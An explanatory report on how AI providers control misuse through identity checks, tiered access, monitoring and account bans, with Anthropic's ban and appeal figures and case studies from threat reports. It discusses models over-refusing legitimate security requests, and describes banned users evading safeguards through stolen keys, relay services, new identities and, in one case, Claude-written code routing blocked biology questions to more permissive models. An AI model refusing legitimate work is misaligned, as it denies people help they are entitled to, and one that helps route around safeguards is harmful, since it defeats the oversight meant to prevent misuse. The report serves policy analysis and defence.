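# Bans, identity checks and tiered access as defences against AI misuse

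## Controlling who uses a model instead of what it will answer

Companies that offer AI models try to prevent people from doing harm with them in two broad ways. One is to control the answers, by training the model to decline harmful requests and adding filters for the ones it misses. The other is to control the users, by checking who they are, limiting how much they can do, watching for misuse and closing the accounts of people who break the rules. Controlling users works only for a hosted model, which runs on servers that its provider or a cloud partner controls. Every request passes through those servers, where the provider can log, hold or refuse it.

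Cybersecurity shows why a provider would want to control who uses a model. A defender might ask a model to find the flaws in a web server's code in order to patch them, and an intruder who has obtained the same code might type the same request in order to break in. The two differ in whose server it is, but the request doesn't show that. A rule that looks only at the text must therefore either refuse both, which fails the defender, or answer both, which helps the intruder. Better refusal robustness, which is how reliably a model keeps declining harmful requests when users try to trick it, doesn't solve this problem. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, used nearly this example ("find vulnerabilities in my code") and conceded that restrictions had slowed down people working in good faith.

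A defender can claim to be authorized, but so can an intruder. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from a US student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused or evaded 12.2% of them. The rate was 21.8% when students mentioned that they had authorization and 11.6% when they didn't. The researchers then removed the claims from the refused requests and tried them again, and the 21.8% fell to 13.7%. Part of that drop may be chance, since retrying only the refused requests can only lower the count. The models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. Still, the suspicion was reasonable, because a claim that anyone can make is weak evidence.

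Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that the provider needs facts about the user that are hard to fake, such as an identity check, an employer or a professional certificate. Under this proposal, the model refuses sensitive topics by default and answers users who have verified the relevant facts about themselves. Honest users gain access to answers the model would otherwise have refused, but they also have to verify themselves for some answers it currently gives freely. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule requiring verification for everything about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries.

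### The path of a request

A customer normally starts by opening an account and accepting a usage policy, the provider's published rules on what its models may be used for. Many later bans are based on these rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers its Claude models, allows searching a system for vulnerabilities only with the owner's authorization, but the request leaves out whether the owner has given it.

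Sign-up is also the natural time for know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a banking practice in which a firm establishes who a customer is and judges the risk they pose. Identity verification is the part of KYC that matches a person to a document, usually with a government ID and a live selfie. Providers can also ask for it later, when a customer asks for more access or an account's activity looks unusual. They hope to catch fraudulent accounts, meaning those opened or used under a false identity, location or payment method.

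A provider learns a little more about customers when they pay, and it also limits how much they can use. A rate limit caps an account's use of a model in a given time. Anthropic's *Rate limits* page also lists monthly spending caps, from $500 on the lowest standard tier to $200,000 on the highest, and new customers may start with a lower cap while they build up a history. Anthropic gives fraud and abuse as one reason. A low starting cap limits what a throwaway account can do in its first days, though it doesn't identify the person using it.

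An account's access tier determines which models or capabilities it can use. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example in which the default model declined a request about an already published software flaw, but the same model did the work for a vetted defender. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Its support pages describe Claude Fable 5.2 as Claude Mythos 5.2 with additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology.

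Anthropic also filters conversations with classifiers, models that look for particular kinds of violation as the conversation happens. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that when a classifier detects one, the company can steer the answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it. Filters produce false positives, wrongly flagging legitimate users or requests. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions and sometimes flagged harmless requests. OpenAI may delay an answer while it runs a further check, and *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that seeing a notice about the check doesn't mean OpenAI has found a violation.

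After a model has answered, the provider can still review the logs and judge the account as a whole instead of single requests. Account-level enforcement means detecting misuse from an account's behaviour and responding with a warning, a limit, a suspension or a ban. OpenAI, for example, sorts its business customers' requests to GPT-5 by risk. A customer whose requests repeatedly reach the high levels gets an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the customer's access to the model. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer who thinks a restriction is wrong can ask support to lift it early. Reviewers also collect abuse signals, which are pieces of information that help them recognise a bad actor, such as a payment detail, a network address or a pattern of prompts. Providers publish some of this information in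 threat reports, which describe misuse they found and stopped.

### The argument for acting on accounts

The case for these controls has four premises: some attempts to defeat refusals will succeed, misuse often takes many requests, the provider sees the user's whole history of requests, and the provider can withdraw access. If all four hold, a provider that can't block every bad answer can still remove users before they finish the harmful work.

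The safest of these assumptions is that some attempts will succeed, because it requires only that refusals be imperfect. The British government's AI Security Institute says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found universal jailbreaks, techniques that override safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. It also found that the expert time needed to find them was rising for some models. If that continues, refusals will stop more amateurs, and account controls will matter mostly against skilled people, who are also best able to evade them.

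The claim about many requests applies only when the harmful project is long, not when the harm lies in one short answer. Suppose monitoring catches 2% of an attacker's requests, independently of one another. A single request escapes detection 98% of the time, but the chance that a hundred all escape is 0.98 to the hundredth power, or about 13%. Weak detection therefore becomes decent detection if the provider can combine results across an attacker's requests. False alarms also accumulate for honest users. If one harmless request in a thousand triggers a false alarm, someone who sends a thousand has a 63% chance of at least one flag, which is a good reason to wait for repeated flags before banning anybody.

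Some misuse is hard to detect without looking at users' activity as a whole. Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, can consist entirely of innocent-looking questions, and only their number and pattern reveal it.

The premise that the provider sees the whole history is much shakier, partly because it requires the provider to keep the data. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic argues that the most sophisticated misuse is spread over many sessions and accounts, so analysing each interaction and immediately discarding it isn't enough. It therefore began keeping business customers' data for 30 days with Fable 5. Customers objected, and Anthropic reversed the policy within three months, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. OpenAI has been testing a system meant to spot patterns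 across related requests without retaining the customer's data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). If it works, providers can detect such patterns while storing less data than Anthropic thought necessary.

The provider also has to know which requests belong together. If each of the hundred requests from the arithmetic above comes from a different account, the provider sees about two flagged accounts and 98 clean ones. To find the pattern, it must recognise linked accounts, which appear separate but are run by the same person or organisation. A thousand people may also look like one customer if they use the model through an intermediary, which is a cloud platform, reseller or application that stands between the model's developer and the user. Banks call this the problem of knowing your customer's customer, which means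 identifying and vetting the people an intermediary serves. Anthropic and OpenAI both let application developers attach an ID to each end user. OpenAI recommends doing so, but neither company requires it.

Banning a user helps only if that person stays out. OpenAI tells application developers that its blocks on individual users depend on the developers preventing blocked users from opening new accounts. Anthropic forbids unauthorised resale and forbids banned users to return through another account, but it can enforce these rules only when it detects violations. A relay service, called a "transfer station" in China, passes many customers' requests through accounts it controls, so a banned customer may not need an account with the provider. A count of banned accounts therefore can't show how many people a provider has stopped. The better measure is how much time and money a person loses because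 of a ban, which researchers have only begun to estimate.

None of these controls works on a model that people can download. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, note that the provider of a hosted model can monitor and limit its use, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and retire the model. The provider can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Users can also remove a downloaded model's refusals cheaply. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 chat model for under $200 of computing. Account controls therefore restrict access only to the capabilities that hosted models have beyond the best downloadable ones. They also work only if the company running the servers wants them to. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty mechanisms for governing models at the point of use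 and found a commercial basis for fifteen already in production, but judged none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the servers itself.

### Four questions about a user

Controlling who uses a model involves four separate questions: whether the user is a real person, which person they are, whether they are entitled to what they are asking for, and whether they are behaving well. People often confuse these questions and tend to assume that a check that answers one also answers the others.

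A live selfie can show that a person, rather than a script creating thousands of accounts, is opening an account. Matching the face to a passport identifies that person. Neither check shows whether the person is allowed to probe a particular company's server. That requires other evidence, such as a professional certificate or the owner's permission, which applies only to the system it was given for. In Wybitul's scheme, an ID check costing under $2 per user gives access to moderately risky biology topics. The check mainly serves to deter misuse and leave a trail for investigators. High-risk topics require a biosafety certification.

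OpenAI's trusted-access program, which gives vetted users capabilities that are blocked or restricted for everyone else, keeps the four questions fairly separate. An individual security researcher who applies must register a physical security key and pass an identity check, and OpenAI warns that doing both doesn't guarantee approval, which is a separate decision. Approved users are still subject to usage policies and the remaining safeguards. The key is required because someone other than the verified person may be using the account. Anthropic has reported misuse involving business customers' stolen credentials, in which case an account is used for harm even though it belongs to a real, known and entitled customer.

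No check at sign-up can establish that a user will behave well. Once they start using the model, the provider can judge their behaviour without knowing their name. The name becomes important after a ban, when the provider has to recognise the same person if they come back.

### Structured access

The general idea predates all of these programs. Toby Shevlane, then at Oxford, named it structured access in 2022, when AI researchers were arguing over what to publish and what to hold back. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, thought this was the wrong question, because withholding information couldn't separate good uses from bad ones. Microsoft researchers, for example, had released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users who found a substitute for the missing code online had full use of the model, and the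 rest couldn't use it at all.

Shevlane's alternative was to let people use the model without giving them its files. This requires two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what, and can be built into the software or into the procedures around it, such as vetting. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or copying the system to escape the use controls. The working example was GPT-3, which OpenAI let approved customers use over the internet under rules about permitted applications. The chapter also covers tiers for different kinds of user, quotas, monitoring and blocking users who break the rules.

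The main objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in companies with a commercial interest in whom they admit. Shevlane replied that open release gives each user a freedom to use the technology but no say over how others use it, and that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access. The first point seems right in that unrestricted use isn't democratic control, but it doesn't make the company's decisions any more accountable. The second depends on somebody actually setting those terms. Four years after Shevlane's chapter, Toh and Jain were still proposing that independent bodies should define the tiers, and described developers as assigning them under their own frameworks. Wybitul also worries that tying names to requests creates a means of surveillance, and that certificates that exist only in some countries shut out legitimate researchers in the others.

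## Anthropic's account bans, 2024 to 2026

Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it banned, appeals it received and bans it overturned. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024, the earliest period covered. Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months. The percentages below are calculated from Anthropic's rounded figures.

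| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals as share of bans | Overturned as share of appeals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

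Between late 2024 and early 2026, the number of appeals grew about as fast as the number of bans, but the number of successful appeals grew 25-fold. By early 2026, an appeal had become about two and a half times as likely to succeed. These rates are approximate because an appeal may concern a ban from an earlier period and one person can appeal several times.

The steady appeal rate is a little surprising. If nearly all of the ten million extra bans had hit throwaway accounts that software opened in bulk, few of the owners would have appealed, and the rate should have fallen. Either the extra bans reached many people who wanted their accounts back, or the operators of bulk accounts appeal too. The higher success rate of appeals is some evidence for the first explanation, since Anthropic presumably wouldn't restore many bulk accounts, but the company may also have become more willing to reverse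 its bans.

### How an account comes to be banned

Anthropic starts screening customers before they send any messages. It has defences against fraudulent sign-ups, and its rules forbid automated account creation, stolen payment methods and use from unsupported countries. It doesn't disclose how it weighs these signals. One user complained of losing an account within 15 minutes of registering, before sending any messages, according to 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), a Chinese article on the bans. If the complaint is accurate, Anthropic must have relied on sign-up information.

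Once the customer starts using Claude, Anthropic checks the exchanges with classifiers, which are themselves Claude models. It also compares digital fingerprints of uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of how accurate the classifiers were at the time. The Anthropic researchers had a Claude model rate how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, on a scale from 1 to 5. They grouped the conversations by topic and compared each group's ratings with how often the classifiers had flagged it. The two agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, but this measures agreement between two AI systems, not agreement with human judges. The classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about "unconstrained" role-play with sensitive themes, and they often missed translations of sexually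 explicit text. They also wrongly flagged programming questions related to security, the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and requests for help with résumés, perhaps because résumés are full of personal details.

Because those mistakes follow a pattern, waiting for several flags before banning anyone protects honest users less well than it would if false alarms were random. A person who edits résumés for a living may set off the same classifier every day and soon look like a repeat offender.

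Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation to detect misuse that no single exchange reveals. A model summarises each interaction, then analyses an account's summaries together. Anthropic applies this method to potentially harmful hacking and to sessions in which Claude operates a computer. Its investigators also compare sudden spikes in an account's activity with typical use, and follow hacker forums and outside reporting for signs of misuse that the automated systems missed.

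To find patterns across accounts, Anthropic built Clio, a system that sorts large numbers of conversations by subject. A model describes each conversation, for example by the task the user wanted done. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and the standard k-means algorithm uses these to group similar descriptions. A model then gives each group a title and a summary and arranges the groups into a hierarchy that staff can browse. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose subjects they knew, and it recovered the right category for 94%. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

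In one case Clio found a large group of conversations from many accounts, all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules by itself. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that someone was coordinating them and removed them. They also used Clio to find accounts reselling access to Claude. Because Clio compares meanings, it caught several schemes that a search for identical text would have missed.

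Clio finds patterns shared by many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't useful for spotting a single case of extreme misuse. That is a serious gap when trying to catch one person planning a catastrophe, but it matters much less for catching spam.

Clio also reduces users' privacy. When Anthropic uses Clio for research, the tool discards groups with too few accounts, and a model removes summaries that contain private information. The safety team switches both protections off and can trace results to individual accounts, though only a few authorised staff may see those results. Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and opened it to some outside researchers, after an audit in which testers failed to identify any users. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on attacking such systems, argues that the audit overlooked the possibility that outsiders might plant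 conversations to expose other people's information.

It is unclear how often a person makes the final decision. Tamkin and colleagues wrote that Anthropic didn't take automated action based on Clio's groups alone, but most bans may never involve Clio. An older statement, Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, describes rules and thresholds that trigger automated actions, with people auditing the systems and deciding the difficult cases. The number of bans suggests that this is still roughly how it works. Software very probably made most of the decisions, because spending ten minutes on each of the 11.4 million bans would have required about 1,900 reviewers working full time for the six months.

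Under its current policy, Anthropic can warn or ban an account on suspicion of a violation alone. A blocked answer doesn't by itself count as a violation. For developers who build Claude into their own software, Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* ties warnings to the amount of suspect activity across the developer's whole account, so a few bad customers could presumably get an honest developer warned.

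A banned user can log in to the closed account and fill out an appeal form, which goes to Anthropic's safeguards team. Users can also export their data, although Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. If Anthropic has paused a whole organisation, members whose own accounts are in good standing can request a review from the login screen.

### Possible reasons for the eightfold rise

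Anthropic doesn't appear to have explained the rise publicly. A change in what it counts is unlikely to be the reason, because the stated grounds were the same for the 1.45 million bans in late 2025 and the 11.4 million in early 2026. The first two periods may not be comparable with the last two, however. With its figures for early 2025, Anthropic (2025) listed only usage policy violations as grounds for action. By the time it published the figures for late 2025, Anthropic (2026) had added breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on supported countries.

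In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it had expanded its systems for detecting violations and restricting accounts in August and September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). That expansion came too late to explain the 11.4 million bans, which date from January to June. If anything, it is a reason to expect a high number for the second half of the year as well.

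Growth in the number of users must explain some of the increase, but Anthropic doesn't publish the number of accounts, so nobody outside the company can calculate a ban rate. Its child-safety reports give a rough indication of how much use has grown. Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in late 2025 and submitted 15,079 reports in early 2026. Of the 2026 reports, 12,614 came from matching files against known images, a method Anthropic had used since at least 2024, so the newer classifier for unknown images accounts for little of the growth. The comparison is loose because the first figure counts pieces of content and the second counts reports. If these reports grew roughly in line with use, then use about tripled while bans rose eightfold.

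That leaves more than half of the rise unexplained. A wave of fraudulent sign-ups or stricter automated rules could account for it. These explanations have very different implications for honest users, but the published totals don't show which one applies.

### Reading the totals

The total counts accounts, not people, so someone who opens a thousand fraudulent accounts can add a thousand to it, while a relay service's shared account adds one. It also combines violations of different seriousness, from signing up in an unsupported country or breaking the terms of service, including any age limits, to using a stolen card or trying to write malware. If most of the 11.4 million were fraudulent sign-ups, the number would mainly reflect how cheaply people can open accounts.

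Anthropic's half-yearly figures don't break down the bans by reason. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, the company also publishes moderation data for the parts of Claude.ai that the law covers. But its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025, so it can't explain a rise that happened afterwards. Anthropic's threat reports describe particular cases in detail, but *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns that these "aren't typical misuse".

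The totals also omit misuse that Anthropic failed to detect. EconoTimes reported that, in its stock market filing, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, before it limited or ended their access. Some of these customers must have used Claude heavily. Anthropic added that the estimate could change as it discovers activity it had missed, and that some users may return through replacement accounts. A higher total could therefore mean that Anthropic is catching a larger share of the misuse, or that it is banning the same people repeatedly.

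Anthropic also told investors in the filing that stricter enforcement could slow its revenue growth. That gives it a reason to be lenient, particularly with large customers, although tolerating fraud and resale also costs a provider money.

Anthropic's figures are hard to compare with other companies' because OpenAI and Google don't appear to publish regular totals of bans, appeals and reversals for ChatGPT or Gemini. Both describe selected cases of misuse, but these don't show how many ordinary users they ban or how many of those bans are mistaken. Anthropic's figures are incomplete, but they let outsiders see that something changed in 2026.

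### How many bans are mistakes

Anthropic overturned 10.6% of the bans that users appealed, but this isn't the error rate for all bans. In total, it reversed 42,000 of 11.4 million bans, or about 0.4%. If the unappealed bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans would be mistakes. The true number is probably between 42,000 and 1.2 million. Innocent users have more reason to appeal than guilty ones, so the unappealed bans are probably wrong less often. But some innocent users give up without appealing, and Anthropic may reject appeals it should accept.

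新智元 went further and treated the low success rate of appeals as evidence that Anthropic would rather punish ten thousand innocent users than let one offender go. The article assumed, without evidence, that most people who appeal are genuine, heavy users. An appeals process would also reject nine in ten appeals if nine in ten of the appealed bans were correct.

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the people it flags if the behaviour it looks for is rare. As a made-up example, suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to serious misusers. Its detector catches 90% of the misusers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 900 misusers and about 100,000 innocent people, so more than 99% of the flagged accounts are innocent. For 90% of flagged accounts to belong to misusers, the detector could flag only about one innocent account in a million.

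Banning all of these accounts automatically would be indefensible, but people could check them first. At ten minutes each, about 17 full-time reviewers could check 100,000 accounts in half a year. Human review is therefore practical where it is most needed, provided that reviewers can tell guilty users from innocent ones by looking at their accounts. They often can't when attackers and defenders phrase their requests identically.

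Flags are much more reliable when the violation is common. If 10 million of the 100 million accounts are fraudulent and the fraud detector has the same error rates, it catches 9 million of them and wrongly flags 90,000 honest accounts, so about 99% of its flags are correct. A provider could reasonably automate these bans, though 90,000 people would still need a working appeals process. If most of Anthropic's bans are for fraud, the overall error rate could be low even if the rate among the few bans for serious misuse is high.

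### Wrongful bans and appeals

The best-documented mistake affected a company called Belo in April 2026. Anthropic cut off more than 60 of Belo's accounts at once, and its email mentioned a usage policy violation but gave no details, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026). Employees lost their conversation histories and the connections between Claude and their other tools. Belo's Patricio Molina complained publicly that the only way to appeal was an online form. Belo got its access back after 15 hours, and the only apparent explanation was that the ban had been a false positive. Tom's Hardware couldn't establish whether the appeal or the publicity had led Anthropic to restore access.

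In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an anonymous forum post from the same month (alpinisme), an employee of an agricultural technology company wrote that about 70 colleagues had woken up to suspension emails. Each email invited the recipient to appeal personally, so the employee at first assumed that the ban was individual rather than company-wide and tried to remember having done something wrong. The company's administrators had received no warning, and a day later the company was still waiting for an answer. Nobody has confirmed the story or reported how it ended.

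Bans related to location can also affect users who have done nothing harmful. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported complaints in October 2026 that Anthropic had closed users' accounts after they verified their identity with Russian documents. One of these users was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic hasn't confirmed that nationality was the reason. If it was, a rule about where people use Claude would have excluded someone who lives outside Russia.

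Users who appeal may not learn why they were banned. 新智元 describes a developer whose paid subscription Anthropic disabled on 3 October 2026. Anthropic rejected the first appeal with a general reference to its usage policy, and the second by saying that the decision was final. Outsiders can't check whether the developer broke a rule. A user who doesn't know the accusation can't offer evidence against it, such as a contract showing permission to test a client's server.

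Anthropic has a plausible reason for saying so little, since a detailed explanation would help abusers avoid detection. That reason is strongest for the signals that led to the ban, such as a payment detail or a pattern of prompts, and much weaker for the rule the user was banned under. Anthropic could tell banned users whether the problem was location, payment or harmful content without revealing how it found out, and honest users would then know what to contest.

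## What the companies' threat reports reveal

Threat reports describe who was misusing AI and what they were doing, but only in a few cases. Ban totals show how much enforcement there is but hardly anything about what the banned people were doing. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes around forty operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. Some of the people involved probably worked for intelligence services, and one produced fake news for villagers in Bangladesh.

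An outsider judging whether a ban helped would want to know how Anthropic noticed the activity, how long it had lasted, what harm it had done, whether the banned users came back and whom Anthropic told. The table gives these facts for five cases with different outcomes.

| Case | How Anthropic noticed | Known duration | Harm before the ban | Came back? | Whom Anthropic told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
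| Data thieves linked to ShinyHunters | Not given | About three weeks on one stolen key | Over a terabyte stolen from one company, and many other break-ins | Not given | Authorities, industry partners, victims |
| Covert platform for virologists | A classifier blocked a request | Not given | None known from the blocked request | Yes, within days | Governments, affected AI labs |
| Phone surveillance in Mali | Not given | Not given | A working system covering about 25 million SIM cards | Not given | Not given |
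| Fake dating apps | Not given | At least two weeks | At least 25,000 people talked to invented partners | Not given | Other AI labs, Apple, Google |
| Political posts in Kenya | A tip from OpenAI | Not given | No real audience found | Not given | Not given |

Twelve of the 25 entries are missing, and Anthropic doesn't give both a start date and a ban date for any of the five cases. A gap under "Came back?" may mean only that Anthropic saw nobody return.

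### How Anthropic noticed

In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that could make the chikungunya virus, which causes a painful mosquito-borne disease, spread more easily or evade the immune system. Such research can support vaccines as well as weapons, and Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm. But the application described civilian researchers working at a military institute, so staff investigated further even though the classifier had blocked the whole exchange. They found a platform that supplied Claude to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. A refusal alone would have left the platform's access untouched, whereas account-level enforcement is meant to use a single flag to find the whole operation, as happened here.

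A studio in China ran more than twenty dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people, and advertised the service as fully human. Its instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the deception. Anthropic doesn't explain how it found the studio, but most of the studio's accounts came through Chinese proxy networks, and Anthropic says its general defences against account abuse often catch such accounts. It may therefore have caught the romance scam because of how the scammers bought access. A scammer with a genuine card in a supported country couldn't be detected this way.

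Tips from outsiders led Anthropic to two of the nine influence operations. OpenAI pointed it to a Kenyan account that had Claude write political posts in batches of fifty, and researchers who track Russia's Wagner mercenaries pointed it to an account producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. The tips show that cooperation works, but also that Anthropic's own systems probably hadn't caught either operation.

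### What the bans came too late to stop

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it. According to Anthropic, suspected affiliates used Claude in attacks on many companies. They took millions of payment card records from one technology provider and reached systems at an airline that held tens of millions of passenger records. They also stole API keys, the codes that let a company's software use a model at the company's expense. They used one of these keys to run further attacks for about three weeks and compromised a French retail chain.

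In another break-in, the group used a single stolen token to take full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A ban after three weeks can protect the next victim, but not the companies whose data the group has already stolen.

The stolen key probably helps explain the delay, because the attackers' requests arrived under a real customer's name. A French-speaking activist also used stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist's software mixed its requests with those of the keys' owners, and the campaign got inside at least 14 of its 42 targets. Verifying the identities of the keys' real owners wouldn't have stopped either campaign.

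Banning an account does not disable software that the user has already built to run locally. One subscriber, probably a consultant to Mali's state intelligence service, used Claude to build a system that monitors all three of the country's mobile networks. Its users can request a dossier on any phone number without showing a court order. The system runs on local computers with local models, and Anthropic acknowledges that the ban stopped only the consultant's further work on it. A cell in Yemen developing guided rockets had also built an offline simulation toolkit by the time Anthropic banned its accounts.

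An earlier espionage campaign shows how quickly attackers' methods spread. Anthropic, which calls the campaign GTG-1002 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, noticed it in September 2025 and spent about ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them. The group had targeted roughly thirty organisations and got into a few. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps, according to the certification company AI CERTs, which also mentioned researchers' concerns about the lack of independent validation. By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted the same way of working, and that anyone could download software that reproduced much of it. The bans may well have ended the group's use of Claude, but they couldn't stop other attackers from using the technique.

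### Coming back or moving elsewhere

Anthropic gives the most detail about what happened after a ban in the case of the virology platform. It banned the accounts in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down the relay networks behind them. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. The scientists using the platform continued to reach Claude through partners that don't retain data.

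The operator also changed the platform so that it sent sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the operator had presented as a fix for excessive refusals. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit its written results. The ban seems only to have delayed the operator by a few days and made them use some new identities. Claude's classifiers were more effective because they kept blocking the most worrying requests, but those requests then went to a competitor.

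Many misusers already have several suppliers, so a ban doesn't force them to find a new one. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warned that threat actors may use different models at different stages of their work. The dating studio used Claude for conversation, a small model from another developer to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model for pictures. A Chinese researcher who had Claude write software for attacking air defences also connected that software to a model on an internal network. A ban by one provider removes one component from such an operation, and the provider often can't tell how hard that component was to replace.

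Banned users return to the same provider often enough that both companies plan for it. OpenAI's earlier report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), described a probably Russian influence operation that had come back to ChatGPT and was using it to write prompts for other companies' video models. Anthropic learned of the Kenyan operation because OpenAI had noticed a repeat offender on its own service. The fake news producer in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Anthropic expects that person to try again and has built detectors for the operation's habits, but doesn't report whether they have caught anyone.

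### Operations that failed anyway

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. Both used VPNs, which hide a user's location, because OpenAI doesn't allow access from China. One group posed as Americans and complained that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills. OpenAI thinks its members worked for a private company with provincial government clients. The other group produced comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy. Its accounts on X also had links to a network that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked.

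OpenAI found that most of the posts got little or no engagement. It placed the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which ranks influence operations from one to six by how far they spread beyond their own accounts. X had also suspended accounts in the network that spread the false data claims, independently of OpenAI's findings. OpenAI banned the operators but doesn't claim that the bans explain their low influence.

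Without evidence that the operation would otherwise have grown, its failure doesn't count as a success for account controls. The accounts gave it a fair chance to find an audience, and it didn't find one. OpenAI also has an interest in the subject, because it depends on the data centres that the posts criticised. That doesn't make its findings wrong, but it may help explain why the company published a separate report on two operations with so little reach.

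Anthropic makes a stronger claim about a French advertising agency that used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites. It says it disrupted the operation early, before the sites could build a real audience. But the agency had registered the sites in mid-2025, and Anthropic disrupted the operation in December 2025 at the earliest. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and attracted little engagement. Lack of interest therefore explains the small audience better than the ban does.

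The Yemeni cell test-fired its rocket, the test apparently failed, and within hours the cell was asking Claude why. Anthropic's safeguards had blocked many of the cell's requests and may have slowed the work. The ban may have prevented a better second attempt, but it had nothing to do with the failure of the first.

Still, early bans can matter, and a company that stops an operation before launch will have little visible harm to report. Anthropic points out that it may see a propaganda campaign being planned, whereas a social network sees only the posts. In June 2026, it banned a surveillance vendor's account at what it considered the pilot stage, and found no evidence that the vendor had used the later stages of its system on real targets. This case is more persuasive than a low engagement count because the vendor still had work to do that Claude could have helped with. It is not known whether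 the vendor finished that work with another model.

### Evidence from the victims' side

A model provider sees what people ask for, but often not what they do with the answers. Google has a wider view because its incident response business, Mandiant, investigates break-ins for the affected companies. The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of its own Gemini models and of other companies' tools. The May edition combines data from Gemini with Mandiant's findings.

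This second source of evidence can reveal attacks that no model provider noticed. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the hackers used a system called exploit_agent. Google found that such tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces. Investigators who find those traces on a victim's machines can ask which model the attackers used and whether its provider had flagged them. Doing this systematically would show how much misuse the providers miss.

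Google's cases also show how little time a provider may have to act. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes one in which attackers used AI agents to take over a cloud resource and then plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours. A provider that reviewed suspicious accounts the next day would have banned these attackers only after they had finished.

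Attackers also don't always need their own account. SecurityBrief reported another case in which an intruder entered a victim's cloud environment and switched on AI services there. Google said it had disrupted several such campaigns by disabling accounts and other assets. As with stolen API keys, the provider has to block the intruder while preserving the customer's access.

Google found what it believes is the first case of attackers using AI to develop a zero-day exploit, which attacks software through a flaw its maker doesn't yet know about. The attackers planned to use it widely. Google credits its discovery of the exploit rather than a ban, and is appropriately cautious in saying that the discovery "may have prevented" this.

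### How the companies choose their cases

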